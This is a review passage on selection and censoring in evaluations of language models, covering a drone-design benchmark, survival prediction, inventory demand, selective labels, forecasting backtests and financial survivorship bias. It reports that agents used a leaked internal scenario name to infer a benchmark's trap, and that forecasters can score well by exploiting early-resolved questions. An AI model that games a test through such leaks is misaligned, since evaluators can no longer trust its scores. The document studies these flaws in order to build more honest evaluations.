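Agents also abandoned good designs. In 9.7% of 504 antenna runs, the agent tried an antenna armour value of 5 or less but submitted 10 or more. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.5 saw 70% survival with a value of 5 and then submitted 10. In another 12.5% of runs, the agent lowered the armour but stopped between 6 and 10. Small batches may partly explain these choices, because a good design can look bad after a few unlucky flights.

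From the start, MiMo-V2-Flash's archive contained 35 flights with an antenna value of 5, and submitting that design unchanged would have won. But the agent noticed that drones got hit only in low wind and concluded that the antenna was too weak. It raised the value to 15 and saw survival fall to 45%, then added armour to other parts as well. It finally submitted a value of 10, and 53.2% of the fleet survived. Afterwards, it wrote that it had never questioned whether the antenna itself was harmful.

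Chen and colleagues also criticise agents for exploring too little. In 74.4% of the antenna runs, the agent tried no more than two values for at least one component. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems, because someone who wants to isolate the effect of the antenna should keep the other parts fixed.

### Marking the explanations

Survival alone can't show whether an agent understood the trap, so three language models marked each run out of 16 points. Eleven points were for causal reasoning: identifying the true mechanism, pointing out the misleading correlation, and giving a detailed, testable explanation. On each of the three criteria, 5–7% of runs got full marks and 87–92% got zero.

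On the antenna trap, the average mark for identifying the mechanism, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 in the runs with the lowest survival to 0.42 in those with the highest. Even so, many agents with a good design couldn't explain the mechanism. On the zone trap, marks for causal reasoning stayed close to zero at every level of survival.

The markers agreed least about causal reasoning. Their agreement was 0.61–0.64 on the three causal criteria and 0.85–0.89 on the others, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many zeros, which lower the statistic even when markers rarely disagree. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the 5–7% figure depends on a few reports about which the markers may have disagreed. Chen and colleagues compared the markers with each other rather than with human experts.

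Some of the zeros may be mistakes. In one of three sample markings in the paper, the marker gave zero for identifying the mechanism because it had no description of the true mechanism to compare the answer with. It had been told to mark a criterion as not satisfied if the evidence was insufficient. One example can't show how often this happened.

The markers also saw only the agent's closing reflection and a summary of its actions. An agent could have worked out the mechanism earlier and left it out of the reflection. So the low marks are good evidence that agents seldom explained the trap, but weaker evidence that they seldom understood it.

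### A scenario name that gave away the trap

In early runs, Chen and colleagues noticed that some agents knew a suspicious amount about the scenario. The simulator's replies included its internal name, which hinted at the trap. One agent inferred from the name, not from any experiment, that conditions would change before the final flight.

Thirteen models repeated the hidden name in their final reports, at rates from 20% of trials for Grok 4.20 to 62% for GLM-5.1. Survival on the affected trials averaged 18.5 points higher than after Chen and colleagues removed the name. This is more than twice the reported effect of removing selection, so such a leak can obscure the effect a benchmark is meant to measure. Searching the reports for the name would miss any agent that used it without mentioning it.

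The paper's main results come from the repaired version. CausalGame's *Leaderboard*, which covers 29 models, lists some higher scores than the paper. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks first there with 70.9%, compared with 64.6% in the paper. The leaderboard could include runs from before the repair, but CausalGame does not explain the gap.

Neither the paper nor the leaderboard includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so their results don't show how well the strongest current models would do. Scores on other benchmarks are a poor guide too, because survival rates across the models in the paper had correlations below 0.35 with most of the general benchmarks that Chen and colleagues checked, including tests of coding and reasoning. The correlation between the agentic and prompting modes was 0.65, so noise in the game's scores probably isn't the only reason for the weak correlations with other benchmarks.

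## Outcomes that are cut off or never recorded

The agents in CausalGame could fly more drones to find out what their archive left out, but people who analyse hospital, shop or loan records usually have only the existing data. The missing facts are often outcomes, such as how long a patient lived, how much customers wanted to buy, or whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Asking a model how long a patient will live

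*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict how long patients with cancer will live. It used MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, and private records from Providence, a US network of 51 hospitals. Both cover lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic and prostate cancer. A program turned each patient's record into a short description, including age, cancer stage and mutations. From this, the model estimated the probability of survival at 21 points over the next ten years. It received no training on these data.

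Zambrano Chaves and colleagues tried nine OpenAI models and chose GPT-5.6-Sol, since superseded, for their main results. For comparison, they trained two standard methods, a Cox model and a random survival forest, on 80% of each dataset. The Cox model assumes that each feature multiplies a patient's risk of death by a fixed factor. The random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, performed better.

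These predictions are difficult to score because many patients had no recorded death, including 65% of the prostate patients in the MSK-CHORD test data. The main score is the censored mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual survival. For patients with no recorded death, it uses a time of death estimated from the survival curve of the training patients. Suppose a patient's record stops after 3 years and the curve suggests a survival time of 7 years. A prediction of 5 years then counts as an error of 2 years, although the patient's actual survival time is unknown.

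The second score, the concordance index, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) gives an example with three patients. A died after 5 years, B died after 10, and C was still alive when the record stopped at 8 years. A died before both B and C, so we can score A against each of them. We can't score B against C, because C may have died before or after B. The concordance index is the share of scorable pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk died first, so random guessing would give about 0.5.

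A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. If it predicted four years for everyone, its average error might be small, but its predictions wouldn't separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If it predicted double each patient's true survival time, it would order the patients perfectly, but its average error would be large.

| Patients | Error in years, GPT-5.6-Sol | Error in years, forest | Concordance, GPT-5.6-Sol | Concordance, forest |
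|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 | 6.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 | 2.16 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Lung, Providence | 4.70 | 4.32 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The forest had better concordance than GPT-5.6-Sol in all ten combinations of cancer and dataset, and usually a smaller error. GPT-5.6-Sol still came surprisingly close for a model that had not trained on the data. It can't have memorised the Providence records, because they are private.

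GPT-5.6-Sol's best results are less certain than they look. The 95% intervals for the two prostate cancer errors overlap, and about two thirds of the "actual" survival times used to calculate those errors are estimates. The model also had a smaller error than the forest for breast cancer at Providence, but only 16% of those test patients had died. Most of the estimated death times in that group hit an upper limit the researchers had set, so Zambrano Chaves and colleagues advise caution about the comparison.

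### Predicting for one patient and analysing a table

Good predictions for single patients don't show that a model can analyse a censored dataset. GPT-5.6-Sol was given one description at a time, never a table in which some records stop early. It could have relied on published survival statistics that were already corrected for censoring. The study's researchers handled all the censored records themselves, using standard methods.

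Someone who analyses a censored table must neither count the living patients as deaths nor exclude them. A model could know the typical outlook for stage 3 lung cancer and still make either mistake.

GPT-5.6-Sol underestimated survival more at longer horizons, as it would if it ignored censoring. The underestimates could also come from training text that describes patients from before newer treatments existed, or from the prompt, which limited survival curves to ten years and so capped predicted survival time at ten years. The study can't distinguish between these causes.

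*HealthAgentBench* (2026) comes closer to testing the analysis itself. Its agents receive tables of cancer patients with known outcomes and predict a survival time for each patient in a separate group. In 29 of 30 runs, the agents had a lower censoring-adjusted error than both a Cox model and a random survival forest. In 25 of 30, they also beat both methods on the integrated Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predicted survival probabilities and actual outcomes.

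An agent that dropped all the censored patients would tend to predict survival times that are too short, and would probably fail such a test. The result is therefore encouraging, but it is indirect because the scores measure the final predictions and not how each agent treated the censored rows. The tasks are also explicitly about survival, and an agent that recognises this can use standard software that handles censoring automatically. It would be more impressive if an agent accounted for censoring when given a spreadsheet of customers and asked how long they usually stay.

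### Why sales understate demand

A shop can sell only what it has, so

sales = min(demand, stock)

Suppose a bakery makes 100 loaves a day, and customers want 80, 95, 110, 130 and 150 loaves on five days. It sells 80, 95, 100, 100 and 100. Average demand is 113 loaves, but average sales are only 95. If the bakery treats 95 as the demand and bakes 95 loaves a day the next week, the same customers will buy 92 a day on average. If it then bakes 92 a day, they will buy about 90. Each time the bakery mistakes sales for demand, it bakes less, so its next sales figures leave out more of the demand.

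If the bakery also records its stock, the three sold-out days are censored. Demand on those days was at least 100, and the analyst can use the likelihood for censored data from the first section. If it records only sales, the analyst has to guess which days were sold out. One clue is that the highest figure, 100, occurs three times.

The bakery could also experiment by baking more bread and seeing whether it sells. Han, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand*, work out when censored sales contain enough information to set good stock levels. One of their algorithms deliberately sets stock levels high to collect the observations it needs.

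### Newsvendor studies that reveal the demand

In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before knowing demand, and any leftovers are worthless. Several groups have tested language models on this and related problems. A model has to deal with censoring in these tests only if the experiment hides the sales that the seller missed.

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, all now old, place orders over 15 rounds. After each round, the model learned the actual demand, even when it exceeded the order. In one condition, each unit cost 3 francs and sold for 12, and the prompt stated that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. In the sample feedback, the model had ordered 185 units and was told that demand was 210, whereas a real newsvendor would know only that all 185 had sold.

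The study found a different bias, in which the models' orders stayed too close to the average demand of 150 even though the models had all the information they needed. The best order in this condition was 225, because at these prices it is best to stock enough to cover demand 75% of the time. GPT-4 ordered 182 on average, close to the average of 177 among human participants in an earlier experiment. When each unit cost 9 francs, the best order fell to 75, but GPT-4 still ordered 175.

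To make this a test of censoring, the figure of 210 would have to be hidden and the model would have to learn the distribution of demand from its own sales. The prompt currently gives the full distribution, so a model could ignore past sales and still find the best order.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on the newsvendor problem and four other inventory tasks. The paper doesn't specify whether the newsvendor agents see demand beyond their stock. In its multi-period task, customers wait for out-of-stock goods and the stock level goes below zero by the amount owed, so an agent can work out the full demand. In the *SabreAgent* (2026) benchmark, unmet demand is lost, but the ordering system still receives the amount. The paper notes that this is unusual for such problems, and that its system therefore doesn't need to experiment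 to estimate demand.

None of these results shows whether a language model would recognise a stockout in a sales record or correct for it.

### Demand that researchers rebuilt in advance

In *InvEvolve*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, to write ordering rules as short programs. One of their tests used real sales of 30 supermarket products, with a year of history and 30 further days for evaluation. The data recorded what customers bought but gave no reliable daily stock levels, so the researchers had to deal with hidden demand.

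The researchers supplied the correction themselves, when they prepared the data. They first excluded products with no sales on 20% or more of the days, partly to avoid frequent stockouts. They then flagged days when sales were zero or unusually low compared with recent sales, allowing for promotions. On a flagged day, they treated the sales figure as a lower limit on demand. They fitted a Poisson model, a standard choice for counts, with the usual likelihood for censored data. Finally, they replaced the sales on each flagged day with

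E[demand | demand ≥ sales]

which is the expected demand given that it was at least as large as sales.

Suppose the model's expected demand is 5 units a day. If a flagged day has 2 sales, the correction raises its demand to about 5.2. If it has no sales, the correction sets demand to 5, because knowing that demand was at least zero adds no information. If the product was in stock that day and nobody wanted it, the correction has added 5 units of demand that didn't exist.

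The flags can also miss real stockouts. If a shop sells its usual 100 units by noon on a busy day and then runs out, its sales for that day look normal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't recover true demand perfectly.

The trained model's rules beat the best of five standard ordering rules for 20 of the 30 products. A deep-learning method did so for 16 and a reinforcement-learning method for 11. The evaluation used the rebuilt demand, so these results show that the model can write good ordering rules once someone else has corrected the data for stockouts. Huang and colleagues kept the original sales figures, so a follow-up test could easily give the model only those figures and score its rules against the rebuilt demand.

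### What 400 refused applicants can hide

With selective labels, the analyst doesn't even have a lower limit for the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, accepts 600 and records 60 defaults. The default rate among accepted applicants is 10%, but to estimate what the rate would have been had it accepted everyone, the lender must allow for the 400 applicants it refused.

Without further assumptions, the default rate for all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 6% (60/1,000), if none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 46% (460/1,000), if all of them would have. As with the clinic questionnaire in the first section, the extremes set the range, which is 40 percentage points wide because the lender refused 40% of applicants. In a matched case where a computer accepted 600 applicants at random, the same 60 defaults would make 10% a good estimate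 for all 1,000.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study how to judge the accuracy and fairness of an algorithm from such data. Without assumptions about selection, the data generally give a range. If the outcomes are missing at random, and every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance, the data give a single answer. For example, suppose that the lender's decisions depended only on income:

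| Recorded income | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults | Default rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 450 | 27 | 6% |
| Low | 500 | 150 | 33 | 22% |

Half of all applicants have a low income, so the estimated default rate for everyone is the average of 6% and 22%, which is 14%. The naive estimate of 10% is too low because three quarters of the accepted applicants have a high income.

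This correction fails if loan officers also use information that isn't in the file, such as impressions from interviews. If they judge people well, the refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same income, and the true rate is above 14%. The file can't show whether this happened.

Ignoring refused applicants can also mislead a lender that regularly retrains its own prediction model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example where one round of retraining on only the accepted applicants moves the model to one end of its permitted range, when the full data would put it at the other end. They propose planning for the worst case among refused applicants instead, using outside knowledge to limit how bad that case can be.

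### Comparing lenient and strict officers

Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with using such differences to evaluate predictions without filling in all the missing outcomes. The basic idea also works for the 1,000 loan applications.

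Suppose the lender randomly assigns 500 applications to each of two officers. The lenient officer accepts 400 applicants, of whom 48 default. The strict officer accepts 200, of whom 12 default. The totals are still 600 loans and 60 defaults.

| Officer | Accepted | Defaults | Lowest possible rate for all 500 | Highest possible rate for all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 400 | 48 | 48/500 = 9.6% | 148/500 = 29.6% |
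| Strict | 200 | 12 | 12/500 = 2.4% | 312/500 = 62.4% |

Because the assignment was random, both groups should have the same underlying default rate, apart from chance differences, so the true rate must lie in both ranges. That leaves 9.6% to 29.6%, half the width of the original range. Most of this narrowing comes from the lenient officer's decisions, and if an officer had accepted everyone, we could calculate the rate directly.

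Stronger assumptions narrow the range further. Suppose the lenient officer would have accepted everyone the strict officer accepts. Then the lenient officer's 400 loans consist of about 200 that both officers would grant, with about 12 defaults, and 200 that only the lenient officer would grant, with the other 36 defaults. The default rate in the second group is 18%. If the 100 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused are at least that risky, at least 18 of them would have defaulted, and the lower end of the range rises to 66/500, or 13.2%.

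The method fails if the assignment isn't random. If the lender sends difficult applications to its strictest officer, the two groups differ from the start. The method also requires a record of who made each decision, so a model can't use it if someone deleted that column as irrelevant.

### Heart patients whom doctors chose to test

Selective labels can cause a prediction model to rank people in the wrong order. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how this happens with models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. These are specialised medical models, not language models, but the problem comes from the labels.

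Doctors can confirm some heart conditions only by catheterisation, threading a thin tube to the heart's arteries. Some of these conditions show clearly on an ECG, but others may not. If the ECG is normal, doctors usually order the invasive test only when something else is alarming, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with hidden disease, which is an example of Berkson's paradox with testing as the shared effect.

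Schubert and colleagues simulated this process. The table applies their testing probabilities to 1,000 patients with the most normal ECG and 1,000 with the most abnormal one. It assumes that 10% of each group have a disease that the ECG can't show. Among the remaining patients, it assumes that 5% in the first group and 35% in the second have a disease that the ECG can show.

| ECG | Patients tested | Disease among the tested | Disease among the untested |
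|---|---|---|---|
| Most normal | 203 of 1,000 | 43% | 7% |
| Most abnormal | 900 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 41.5% |

A model that perfectly learned the risk of tested patients would assign a slightly higher risk to a normal ECG than to an abnormal one, and that order is badly wrong for untested patients.

The results from real patients fit this explanation. Schubert and colleagues fine-tuned three ECG models on catheterised emergency patients to predict which of them would need a procedure to restore blood flow. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.740–0.770 among catheterised patients. Among untested patients, it was 0.381–0.478 for predicting death or another major heart problem within 30 days, so patients with higher scores tended to be at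 lower risk.

Those two figures measure different outcomes, because nobody knows which untested patients needed the procedure, and some of the drop could come from that difference. A doctor's decision to operate also depends on more than the disease. For example, doctors may avoid operating on frail patients, who are more likely to die anyway, so a model trained on operations could learn to give those patients low scores.

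A second experiment avoids part of this problem by changing the disease the models learn to predict while keeping the untested patients and their outcomes the same. The models were trained on a Chinese hospital dataset in which every patient had undergone the invasive test. A model trained on heart attacks caused by a blocked artery scored 0.709 among the untested emergency patients. One trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. In the tenth of patients with the lowest angina scores, 34.3% had a major heart problem within 30 days, compared with 5.7% in the tenth with the highest scores.

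NSTEMI, a type of heart attack, can also leave the ECG normal. Schubert and colleagues expected it to be harder to learn from ECGs, but the model trained on it scored 0.680. So whether a condition can leave the ECG normal doesn't by itself predict which models will fail.

Reweighting the data didn't reliably solve the problem either. In the simulation, weights based only on the ECG didn't prevent the reversal. Weights based on the true chance of testing did, but they included information that was unavailable to the ECG model and that an analyst would seldom have in practice.

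### Outcomes that look complete

Some records look complete even though an earlier decision prevented anyone from observing the outcome. Shen and colleagues studied 2,497 patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest. In 1,429 cases, doctors withdrew or limited life support, or another fatal problem intervened, before anyone could know whether the patient would have recovered. Most of these records end in death. If an analyst naively counted those deaths as failures to recover, a model trained on the data would largely learn when doctors stop treatment.

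The 1,429 unknown outcomes alone leave a range about 57 percentage points wide for the share of patients who would have recovered with continued treatment. Shen and colleagues narrowed this uncertainty with three to five medical expert assessments per patient, which they treat as informed opinions, not true outcomes. When they trained a model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on patients whose outcomes were known. This doesn't show which version is better, because the experts could be wrong about the unknown cases.

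A language model would not detect the problem in these records by checking for empty cells. Detecting it requires knowing that doctors sometimes withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, and that the patient's death then seems to confirm their expectation.

A non-exhaustive search found no studies that give language models lending, hiring or triage records with selective labels and check whether the models allow for the missing outcomes. Among hiring studies, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares the accuracy and demographic bias of several models with those of a specialised hiring model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) measures how a model's assessment of a CV changes with the applicant's qualifications and name and with the scoring format. Neither tests whether a model recognises that an employer's records can't show how well the rejected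 applicants would have done the job.

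## Forecasting questions and financial data that leave out failures

Researchers often test a language model's forecasting by asking it about events that have already happened but shouldn't be in its training data. This method, called backtesting, gives a score immediately instead of after months. It can use only questions whose answers are already known, so the questions are a selected sample.

### Questions that resolve early

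Suppose someone asked in January 2020 whether an event would happen before January 2030. By January 2025, the question may have resolved "yes", but it can hardly have resolved "no", because five years remain. If a dataset built in 2025 contains only resolved questions, this question's inclusion shows that its answer is almost certainly "yes".

Suppose there are 1,000 independent questions of this kind, each about an event with a 20% chance of happening within the ten years. If the risk is constant over time, about 106 of the events happen in the first five years. The table gives two forecasters' Brier scores, which are the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Lower scores are better.

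| Questions scored | "Yes" | "No" | Brier score, always 20% | Brier score, always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those resolved by January 2025 | 106 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| All 1,000, in January 2030 | 200 | 800 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The first forecaster gave exactly the right probabilities but looks much worse in 2025 than one who answers "yes" to every question. The 894 open questions are censored, and dropping them is the same mistake as averaging the lifetimes of only the phones that failed.

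In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated a perfect forecaster and found that the forecasts looked too low until every deadline had passed. He then examined 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Only 35 had deadlines after the data collection date, but including them raised the frequency of events for given forecasts by 1.47 percentage points.

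The fix is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if its answer is known. This can mean a long wait. A 2008 earthquake forecast for California covers 30 years, so nobody can score it fully until 2038. Lehmann recommends asking forecasters to give a probability for each year, so that their forecasts can be scored up to the present.

### Leaks in published forecasting tests

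Early resolution can also reveal that the answer is "no". Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a 2025 backtest could include the question only if it had already resolved "no".

A model could work this out if it knew the date of the test and that every question had an answer. That would be correct reasoning about a selection rule, as the Monty Hall problem requires, but it would be useless for predicting the real future, where there is no guarantee that a question has resolved. A model can therefore score well on a badly built test by recognising selection, and the score can be mistaken for forecasting skill.

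Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues (2024) had resolved early, including one that asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The figure was at least 10% in a dataset by Tao and colleagues (2025).

Even a leak affecting 3.8% of questions can matter. If a forecaster who doesn't use the leak gives each of these events a 20% chance and all of them happen, those questions add 0.64 × 0.038, or 0.024, to the forecaster's average Brier score. They add nothing to the score of a model that exploits the leak. With 10% of questions affected, the difference is 0.064. Paleka and colleagues don't show that any model exploited the leak, only that the published scores can't rule it out.

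Their remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could be verified by the test date. This amounts to Lehmann's rule, and it leaves fewer questions.

They also describe how search engines can leak later information. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 showed the city's virology institute prominently, though it became internationally known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Although the pages may be old, the search engine probably ranked them using information about what became important later. Other pages have the wrong date or were changed after publication.

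The effect of such leaks varies. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system that searches the web, used a language model to flag search results containing later information. In a checked sample, the model caught leaks in 3.2% of the results and missed them in 1.8%. The paper removed the flagged forecasts in one test and assumed no skill on the suspect questions in another, and concluded that leaks did not materially affect its results.

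### Questions written from the news

To get more questions, some researchers have a language model write them from news articles published after the event, which introduces another selection effect. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been $0. But newspapers write little about a company after it closes, so a model working from later articles is unlikely to produce that question, and the resulting test would contain too few failures.

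News also favours things that happened over things that didn't. One generated question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would ask that beforehand, so the fact that it was asked suggests the answer is "yes".

To measure such clues, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 text classifier on one set of news-based questions and gave it no information about the events. It reached up to 80% accuracy on four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where people write the questions, its accuracy was 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

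Filtering helps with some of these problems. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 745,000 candidate questions from news articles and kept 52,183. Over 40% of the questions that passed earlier checks still contained the answer in their text. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

For their test set, Chandak and colleagues also looked up when each event was first settled, because newspapers sometimes report events late. Only 64% of the questions passed this check. The researchers acknowledge that using only news still skews the questions, and filtering cannot add questions that were never written.

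### Measuring how much a model remembers

A model may also remember the answer from its training text. Testers usually check for this by comparing scores on questions that resolved before and after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. A much better score on the earlier questions suggests that the model memorised answers.

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that this check is unreliable. Even without leakage, a model's forecasts tend to get worse with time after its cutoff, because its information about things like who is in office or leading in the polls goes out of date. They scored five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so memorised answers couldn't have helped. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd's forecast.

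They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are consistent with a wide range of scores without leakage. A model with a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff could score anywhere from 0.15 to 1 without leakage. More data of the same kind won't narrow the range, as with the clinic questionnaire in the first section.

Narrowing it requires an outside reference, and they offer two. One is a known cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised answers stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy at that date suggests leakage. The other is a comparison model that can't have memorised the answers but whose forecasts lose accuracy over time in the same way.

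| | Brier score before the cutoff | Brier score after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Clean comparison model | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The usual check would count the whole 0.04 as leakage. Judging by the comparison model, 0.03 of it comes from ageing knowledge and 0.01 from leakage, so the tested model's adjusted score is 0.16 instead of 0.15. The comparison model must be a good match for the tested model. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the comparison, which is too weak to show much ageing, their leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055.

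A vague memory can distort a score almost as much as a clear one. Suppose a model would honestly give a 20% chance to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.64. If a faint memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16, which is three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would bring. In general, if leakage moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, then

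improvement from leakage = honest Brier score × w(2 − w)

Leakage therefore matters most for surprising outcomes, where the honest score is poor.

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by planting leaks. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on artificial news articles about 988 forecasting questions, along with other text. The training text was the same for both, except that only the first copy's articles gave the outcomes. The first copy's Brier score was better by 0.063 with 64 articles per question, but there was no clear difference with none.

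The cutoff method detected the planted leak at the right date but overestimated its size, giving 0.052 when the true average was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which also shifted the model's forecasts towards "no" on later questions and lowered its scores on them. A jump at the cutoff is therefore better evidence that leakage exists than of how large it is.

Using the same method, Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 when the comparison models came from other companies. When they instead compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that older GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes were known, they found a jump of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The other models could still have jumps that the first comparison missed, because it could reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.05 to 0.11.

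None of these adjustments deals with early resolution. A model that doesn't remember the outcome could still infer it from the question's inclusion in the test.

### Companies that have left the stock market

Financial researchers backtest trading strategies on past prices, and many use a list of companies that exist today. Suppose an investor could choose from 100 companies. Over the next year, 90 of them gain 12% each, and the other 10 lose 60% each and leave the stock exchange. Someone who put the same amount into all 100 would earn

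0.9 × 12% − 0.1 × 60% = 4.8%

A backtest on the 90 companies still listed would show an average return of 12%. A language model choosing from those 90 at random would also earn 12% on average, so it would appear to beat the market despite having no skill.

*Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) backtests a strategy on India's NIFTY Smallcap 250 index over nine years. The strategy returned 26.17% a year when tested on only the index's current members, and 21.23% when tested on all 1,437 companies that had belonged to it. Over nine years, the first rate would multiply an investment by about 8.1 and the second by about 5.7.

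Some of the 1,185 excluded companies had grown too large for the index, so not all were failures. The size of the bias also depends on the market. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.9% a year for mutual funds and states that the effect is larger when selecting individual stocks.

Tests of language models often make the problem worse by using only a few famous companies. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) criticises studies that rely on shares such as Tesla and Amazon, which a researcher would probably not have chosen without knowing how well the shares had performed.

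Knowing the direction of a bias can show that a conclusion holds despite it. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) tested trading strategies developed by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 on a list of shares that left out nearly all delisted ones. This should have made the strategies look better than they were. The study still reached a null result, so the missing companies don't undermine its conclusion.

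A researcher can also filter the forecasting tasks. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), only 130 of 412 candidate tasks passed a screen for predictability. The study's larger trained model scored 54.23 on those tasks and 35.17 on all 412, where it still ranked first of six systems. The smaller model fell from 46.52 to 25.91, behind GPT-5.6 and a simple rule that follows recent price trends. Scores on the screened tasks are useful only if an investor can tell in advance which prices are predictable.

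### What survivorship may do to the models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 on language models in finance. Only two (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias, while 26.8% acknowledged that a model might use information from the future.

They argue that survivorship affects more than backtests. Questions written after the event rarely ask about bankrupt companies, as in the example from Paleka and colleagues, so they leave out the cases that matter most for managing risk. Training text also contains more about large, successful companies, so a model may learn what companies are like from the ones that lasted.

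To support this last claim, Kong and colleagues cite one study in which models favoured large companies when the evidence conflicted, and another in which models were more confident about larger companies. Both findings fit their explanation, but neither separates survivorship from other possible causes. Large companies also get more press coverage, and a cautious investor might reasonably prefer them. A more direct test would compare a model's judgements of similar companies, some of which later failed, using only information from before the failures.

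Most of this work shows that selection distorts tests of language models, not that the models reason badly about selection. When researchers leave bankrupt companies out of a backtest, the model usually plays no part in choosing the companies and may have no information showing that the list is incomplete.

### Do the models allow for selected evidence?

One could test this by giving a model several success stories about a type of business, varying how they were chosen, and asking it to estimate the chance that a new business will succeed. A non-exhaustive search found no such forecasting experiment.

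Models trained only on resolved questions provide little evidence about whether language models recognise and correct for selection. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B with rewards based on resolved outcomes and discarded questions that could not be resolved with high confidence. The model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179. But only questions with known outcomes can be scored, so this test can't show whether what the model learned fails on questions that stay open or have unclear outcomes.

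Limited evidence suggests that models can misread news coverage. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, partly because models relied on rumours or gave too much weight to the latest reports. In one answer about a company's leadership, the model treated the absence of recent news as a reason for more confidence. This is sensible if reporters follow the company closely and the search would have found their articles, but it would be a mistake if nobody covers the company, much like answering "no" from an incomplete list of paper titles.

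Coverage of wars is similarly uneven. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that a major news database largely misses reports in languages such as Hausa and Burmese. The study tests how well GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, both now old, predict whether conflicts in 22 countries will escalate. It is designed to measure whether the models know less about poorly covered wars, not whether they allow for the missing reports.

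The closest direct test involves workplace policy. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) gave seven small or medium-sized open models 45 short documents about remote work, of which 35 argued for one side and 10 were neutral. The models then made six decisions, each scored 0 for the office-centred option, 1 for a hybrid and 2 for the remote one. Changing which side the documents favoured moved the average score by about 0.6 points.

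In another condition, the models received a warning that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have over-represented one view, with an instruction to "treat prevalence as unrepresentative". The warning reduced the effect by an average of only 0.025 points, which could easily be chance. A general warning also did little to help people in the urn experiment by López-Pérez and colleagues.

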